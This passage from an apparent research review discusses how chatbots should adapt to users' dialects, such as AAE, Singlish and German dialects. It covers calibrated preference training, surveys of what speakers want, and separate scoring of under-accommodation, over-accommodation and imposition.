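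A larger set of 60,000 pairs, which made up a third of the data, raised convergence in all four training runs, by 0.090, 0.023, 0.030 and 0.027. It also made the model use dialect with Standard English users, adding between 0.10 and 1.06 dialect features per 100 words to its replies. Singlish users got up to 9.47 times as many of the trained features as they had used themselves, while AAE users got less than half as many.

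The one-sided pairs had taught the model that dialect was better without showing it when to stop. Kou and colleagues therefore designed calibrated pairs, which make three kinds of comparison:

- For a dialect user, a reply with roughly the user's amount of dialect is better than a standard reply.
- For a dialect user, that same reply is also better than one with dialect in every sentence.
- For a Standard English user, a standard reply is better than one full of dialect.

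With 60,000 calibrated pairs, OLMo-2-1B's convergence on the held-out features rose by 0.173 over the comparison models. Replies to Standard English users gained only 0.001 dialect features per 100 words, indistinguishable from zero. One-sided pairs made with the same updated software raised convergence by a similar amount, 0.201, but also added 0.378 features per 100 words to replies to Standard English users. The main benefit of calibration was therefore to avoid adding dialect features to those replies, rather than to increase convergence.

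The researchers also removed each kind of restraint in turn. Without the comparisons against exaggerated dialect, convergence rose by 0.583, but the model kept using dialect heavily even when users asked for Standard English. Without the comparisons for Standard English users, convergence rose by only 0.008. Perhaps the model needed examples of both kinds of user to learn to base its choice on how the user writes.

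Kou and colleagues fine-tuned the model on dialect replies, then applied preference optimization on pairs of standard replies, and convergence did not rise. The later training on standard replies may have erased what the model had learned. Fine-tuning on dialect replies made the largest difference in *DiaLLM*, but *DiaLLM* trained each model to use one dialect with everyone and found the features immediately after fine-tuning.

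Calibrated pairs failed three of the five criteria the researchers had set in advance. The density of trained features in AAE replies was only 17% of the user's, and the model did not follow changes in a user's density as closely as required. After users asked for Standard English, it still used 0.68 more dialect features per 100 words than the comparison models.

The method worked less well on a larger model, Qwen3-8B. Calibrated pairs raised its convergence by 0.017, short of the 0.02 minimum the researchers had set, while one-sided pairs raised it by 0.154.

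## When answering in the standard variety is not a failure

Kou and colleagues' calibrated pairs teach a model to use roughly as much dialect as the user does. The researchers needed a target to train toward, but they don't claim this one is right. They leave it to speakers of each variety to decide whether and when a model should answer in it.

A spontaneous-use score also needs a target. OLMo-2-7B uses almost no AAE in its default replies, which is a failure only if it should use more. If it should use none in that situation, its score is close to perfect.

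Among people, the right amount of dialect is often small. Knowing when to use less, as Foxy Boston did with a stranger, is part of a speaker's competence. Kou and colleagues summarize research on how people adapt their speech, which distinguishes convergence, or shifting toward the other person's variety, from maintenance, or keeping one's own. Speakers who can converge may choose not to. A pharmacist from Ohio can understand a Jamaican customer perfectly well and still answer in her own English. If she switched to Jamaican Patois, he might think she was mocking him.

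The target therefore depends on what users expect. *Making the case for audience design in conversational AI* (2022) argues that designers should take account of people's expectations, including their beliefs about language. The simplest way to learn what users expect is to ask them.

### What Black Americans wanted

*My LLM might Mimic AAE* surveyed 104 Black Americans familiar with AAE. The survey described seven situations, including AI assistants for work and for personal tasks, a customer-service bot, autocomplete for emails and text messages, and an avatar teaching an online course. For each one, respondents chose among five options: the system always uses Standard English, it always uses AAE, it detects the user's variety and matches it, it has a setting for switching between the two, or the respondent has no preference as long as it works.

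Respondents mostly chose Standard English or the setting. They leaned toward Standard English in formal situations, most clearly for email, and were more open to AAE in casual ones. They accepted automatic matching more for text messages than elsewhere, perhaps because autocomplete continues the user's own words and the user sends the result under their own name.

The researchers conclude that Black Americans want, at a minimum, the option of AAE and the freedom to decide when to use it. This doesn't necessarily mean they want AAE by default, since someone who wants the option may still choose Standard English most of the time.

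A dialect-input test measures only automatic matching, which was not one of the two leading answers. A chatbot that used Standard English until the user switched it to AAE would fit both answers but score about zero on the test. The test would give a perfect convergence ratio to a chatbot that matched every user exactly, even though this would take the choice of dialect away from people who wanted to make it themselves.

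The researchers also had 228 Black Americans judge passages without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The researchers had explicitly told the models to write AAE and given them authentic examples. Annotators rated how much they agreed with six statements, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from -2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The table gives average ratings for two of the statements.

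| Text | Contains AAE features | "I would be offended if a chatbot said this" |
|---|---|---|
| AAE interviews, human | 0.18 | -0.78 |
| AAE interviews, GPT-4o-mini | 1.18 | -0.86 |
| AAE tweets, human | -0.57 | -0.96 |
| AAE tweets, Llama 3 | 0.57 | -0.07 |
| Standard English radio interviews, human | -0.55 | -1.48 |

The models' AAE was more noticeable than that of real speakers. Annotators generally didn't find it mocking or offensive, but they slightly agreed that Llama's tweets were mocking and were neutral about whether those tweets would offend them.

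Even a chatbot that wrote exactly like an AAE speaker might make some people uncomfortable. Annotators rejected the idea of being offended by either variety, but less firmly for the words of real AAE speakers (-0.78) than for Standard English (-1.48). The topics of the interviews may explain some of this difference.

Black Americans also speak Standard English. Annotators slightly agreed that the human radio interviews sounded like something a Black American would say (0.15), and slightly disagreed about the human tweets (-0.30). The tweets may have contained little AAE, but the radio result alone is a reason not to assume a standard reply is foreign to the person receiving it.

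Preferences may also depend on whether the reply is written or spoken. In *Finding A Voice*, AAE speakers often rated text chatbots that used AAE below those that used Standard English, but they favoured spoken chatbots with an African American voice and a little AAE. The text chatbots often respelled words to suggest pronunciation, more than three times per turn at the highest intensity. A voice can convey pronunciation without strange spellings, so a target for dialect use based on text may be wrong for a voice assistant.

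### Understanding without answering in kind

German dialect speakers also differ over whether they want replies in dialect. *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects and related regional languages about possible tools for these varieties. The table shows how many considered each tool useful.

| Tool | Understands dialect | Answers in dialect |
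|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistant, such as Siri | 71% | 48% |
| Chatbot | 52% | 34% |

Some respondents worried that a system wouldn't reproduce their dialect accurately. Spelling is particularly difficult. Since 65% opposed a standard spelling for their dialect, any spelling a chatbot chose would probably look wrong to many of them.

The survey spread through social media, mailing lists and dialect societies, and about a third of respondents were actively involved in preserving their dialect. This group was more favourable to chatbots that answer in dialect, so support among German dialect speakers in general may be lower than 34%. Speakers of Low German, which is officially recognised as a language, were also more favourable than other respondents from Germany and Austria. These percentages don't carry over to AAE, which has a very different social history, but they show that people can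 want a system to understand their dialect but not to answer in it.

A reply in the standard variety doesn't show whether the system understood. Amazon's Rufus failed on most product questions that left out the copula, and answering in dialect would not have helped those shoppers. A tester should therefore check whether the answer is right before judging whether its language was suitable.

### One list of features for users, another for models

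Oh and colleagues designed their data to separate understanding a dialect from answering in it. They started with eWAVE, an atlas of 235 grammatical features found in varieties of English around the world. Earlier projects had used such features to convert both users' messages and models' replies into dialect, but Oh and colleagues suspected that many would sound wrong coming from a model.

Linguists and native speakers rated how common each feature is in their own country, from 1 (not used) to 4 (required). Another column, headed "Model Mirror?", recorded whether a model should use the feature itself. One linguist made these decisions for Australian English and three other varieties. For Irish, Scottish, Indian, Nigerian and Philippine English, three people decided by majority.

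Every annotator rated the filler "like", as in "He was, like, very angry", as common, but all of them said that models should not use it. The result was two lists for each variety, one of features that users write and a shorter one of features suitable for models. Depending on the variety, annotators rejected up to 90% of the atlas's features for models.

To check this decision, Oh and colleagues made two versions of the same model replies, one from each list, and had native speakers compare 100 pairs per variety. The table shows which version the speakers preferred as a model's reply, and how often the annotators' ratings for models agreed with the atlas's ratings of how common each feature is.

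| Variety | Agreement with atlas | Preferred model list | No preference | Preferred user list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 2% | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Indian | 2% | 53% | 41% | 6% |
| Irish | 27% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Nigerian | 31% | 91% | 1% | 8% |
| Philippine | 7% | 88% | 7% | 5% |
| Scottish | 25% | 74% | 22% | 4% |

The agreement figures suggest only a lower limit on acceptance rates, because annotators could accept a feature but rate it as more or less common than the atlas does. Oh and colleagues left out features that the atlas lists as absent from a variety, so a rejected feature presumably always counts as a disagreement. If so, annotators accepted at least 31% of the features for Nigerian English, 27% for Irish and 25% for Scottish. The 90% figure therefore can't describe these three varieties, and it is not evidence about AAE, which the study did not cover.

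The instructions may also have inflated the rejections. The researchers told the people rating the features that models should respond "in a grammatically correct manner". A rater who associates correct grammar with the standard variety could take this as a reason to reject almost anything else. In a related comparison with an older system's output, the instructions explicitly discouraged constructions such as double negatives. If the speakers who compared the two lists received similar guidance, their preferences partly reflect it.

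The speakers also never saw a Standard American version of the replies, so their choices show that they preferred less dialect to more, but not whether they preferred some dialect to none. A model can still misuse a feature that speakers approve of. For example, one Australian reply made from the model list begins "That there sounds like an exciting adventure!"

Even with these weaknesses, the two lists show a problem with any test that rewards every dialect feature. Suppose an atlas lists 50 features for a variety, and its speakers approve of models using 5 of them. One reply uses 4 approved features, and another uses the same 4 plus 8 that the speakers rejected. A test that gives a point per feature scores the replies 4 and 12, so the reply that speakers would like less gets the higher score. The reward used to train the *DiaLLM* models has the same problem.

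Oh and colleagues' own benchmark partly has this problem. In its reply-choosing task, one of the three sets of conversations applies the user list to both sides, so answers counted as correct can contain features the annotators ruled out for models. The task also doesn't measure whether the model knows how much dialect to use, because the options differ by dialect. To measure that, a test should credit only features on the model list and use the longer user list to check understanding.

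### The case for answering in dialect

The standard variety is still not a safe choice everywhere. HUMAIN Chat's formal reply to a casual Egyptian greeting sounds unnatural, while a relaxed Standard English reply to an AAE speaker may not.

Standard replies can also sound unnatural in English. When Fleisig and colleagues had people rate GPT-3.5's plain replies, speakers of the eight nonstandard varieties found them about 8% less natural than American and British speakers found theirs. A Singaporean described some replies as "too formal" and "a little robotic". But the replies to nonstandard varieties scored about 10% higher for respect, possibly because people associate the standard variety with respect. Americans and Britons complained of stiffness too, so some of it comes from the usual chatbot style rather than the lack of dialect.

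Speakers were also divided about the replies as a whole, some of which imitated their dialect. Some Nigerians enjoyed them, but one felt "stereotyped a bit". An AAE speaker said that people who use the dialect are used to switching between varieties, but "a chatbot can't make those tweaks", so its replies seemed slightly off. Better grammar alone would not answer this objection, which is about when the chatbot should switch.

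Kou and colleagues cite work arguing that generative AI reproduces standard-language ideology, the belief that one variety is correct and the others are errors. If a chatbot answers every serious question in Standard English, its users may conclude that other varieties are unsuitable for serious subjects. Oh and colleagues' instructions show how easily "grammatically correct" can come to mean "standard".

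The studies discussed here did not measure whether chatbots' replies change anyone's beliefs. Blaschke and colleagues offer some indirect evidence from a survey about dialect. Of their respondents, 54% thought more technology in their dialect would make it more attractive to younger people, and 31% said they would use their dialect more often if suitable tools existed. These are predictions by people who cared enough about dialect to answer the survey. Poor imitations could also do harm, since chatbots can produce stereotyped dialect when asked for it.

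Offering a choice is easier to justify than matching dialect automatically, because speakers don't have to agree on whether a chatbot should use their dialect. People who dislike it can leave the setting off. But they have a real choice only if the model can write the dialect well when they turn the setting on, so a model that defaults to the standard variety still needs to have learned the dialect.

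### Three errors to score separately

Once a tester has decided how much dialect fits a situation, a model can fail to match that amount in several ways. Kou and colleagues distinguish under-accommodation, over-accommodation and imposition. The following examples are invented.

Under-accommodation is using less dialect than the situation calls for. Suppose someone has turned on AAE for text messages and types "I ain't got" to a friend. The phone suggests "any time today", but an AAE speaker might well write "no time today". The suggestion is an error because the user chose AAE and the message is in the user's own voice. If a customer-service bot was meant to use Standard English, it would not be an error for it to write "You don't have any time left to return this" to the same person.

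Over-accommodation is using more dialect than the user does. For example, a user writes, "My laptop keep shutting off. What should I do?" and the chatbot answers, "Laptops be doing that. It ain't nothing but dust, and the fan done got clogged." The user's two sentences contain one AAE feature, the missing "-s" in "keep". The reply, also two sentences long, contains four: habitual "be", "ain't", negative concord and perfective "done". Each is possible in AAE, but together they read like a caricature of the user. Kou and colleagues measure the share of replies whose dialect density is more than twice the user's. A tester should calculate the user's density from several messages where possible, because a single feature in a short message is a poor guide to how someone writes.

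Imposition means using dialect with someone who hasn't used any. Suppose a user with an Atlanta address writes, "My laptop keeps shutting off. What should I do?" and the chatbot replies, "It be overheating. Clean the fan." Even one dialect feature is an error here, because the chatbot has apparently guessed how the user talks from where they live. A no-cue test can detect this error, which a test that sends only dialect messages would miss. When Kou and colleagues trained models to match their users, they allowed at most one extra dialect feature per 2,000 words (0.05 per 100) in replies to Standard English users.

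Averaging these errors can hide them. Suppose the target for users who have chosen AAE is 2 features per 100 words. If a model uses no features in its replies to half of these users and 4 per 100 words in its replies to the other half, its average is 2, even though every reply misses the target. Training can also replace one error with another, as when one-sided preference pairs made a model use more dialect with everyone.

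The definition of over-accommodation needs one addition, because the user's own rate of dialect features is sometimes too high a limit. If someone asks in AAE for a cover letter to a bank, a letter with half as much AAE as the request would not count as over-accommodation, but it would probably still contain more than the applicant wants. The limit should be the user's rate or the rate that suits the task, whichever is lower. The rate that suits a cover letter is normally zero, so a model that writes it entirely in Standard English makes none of the three errors.
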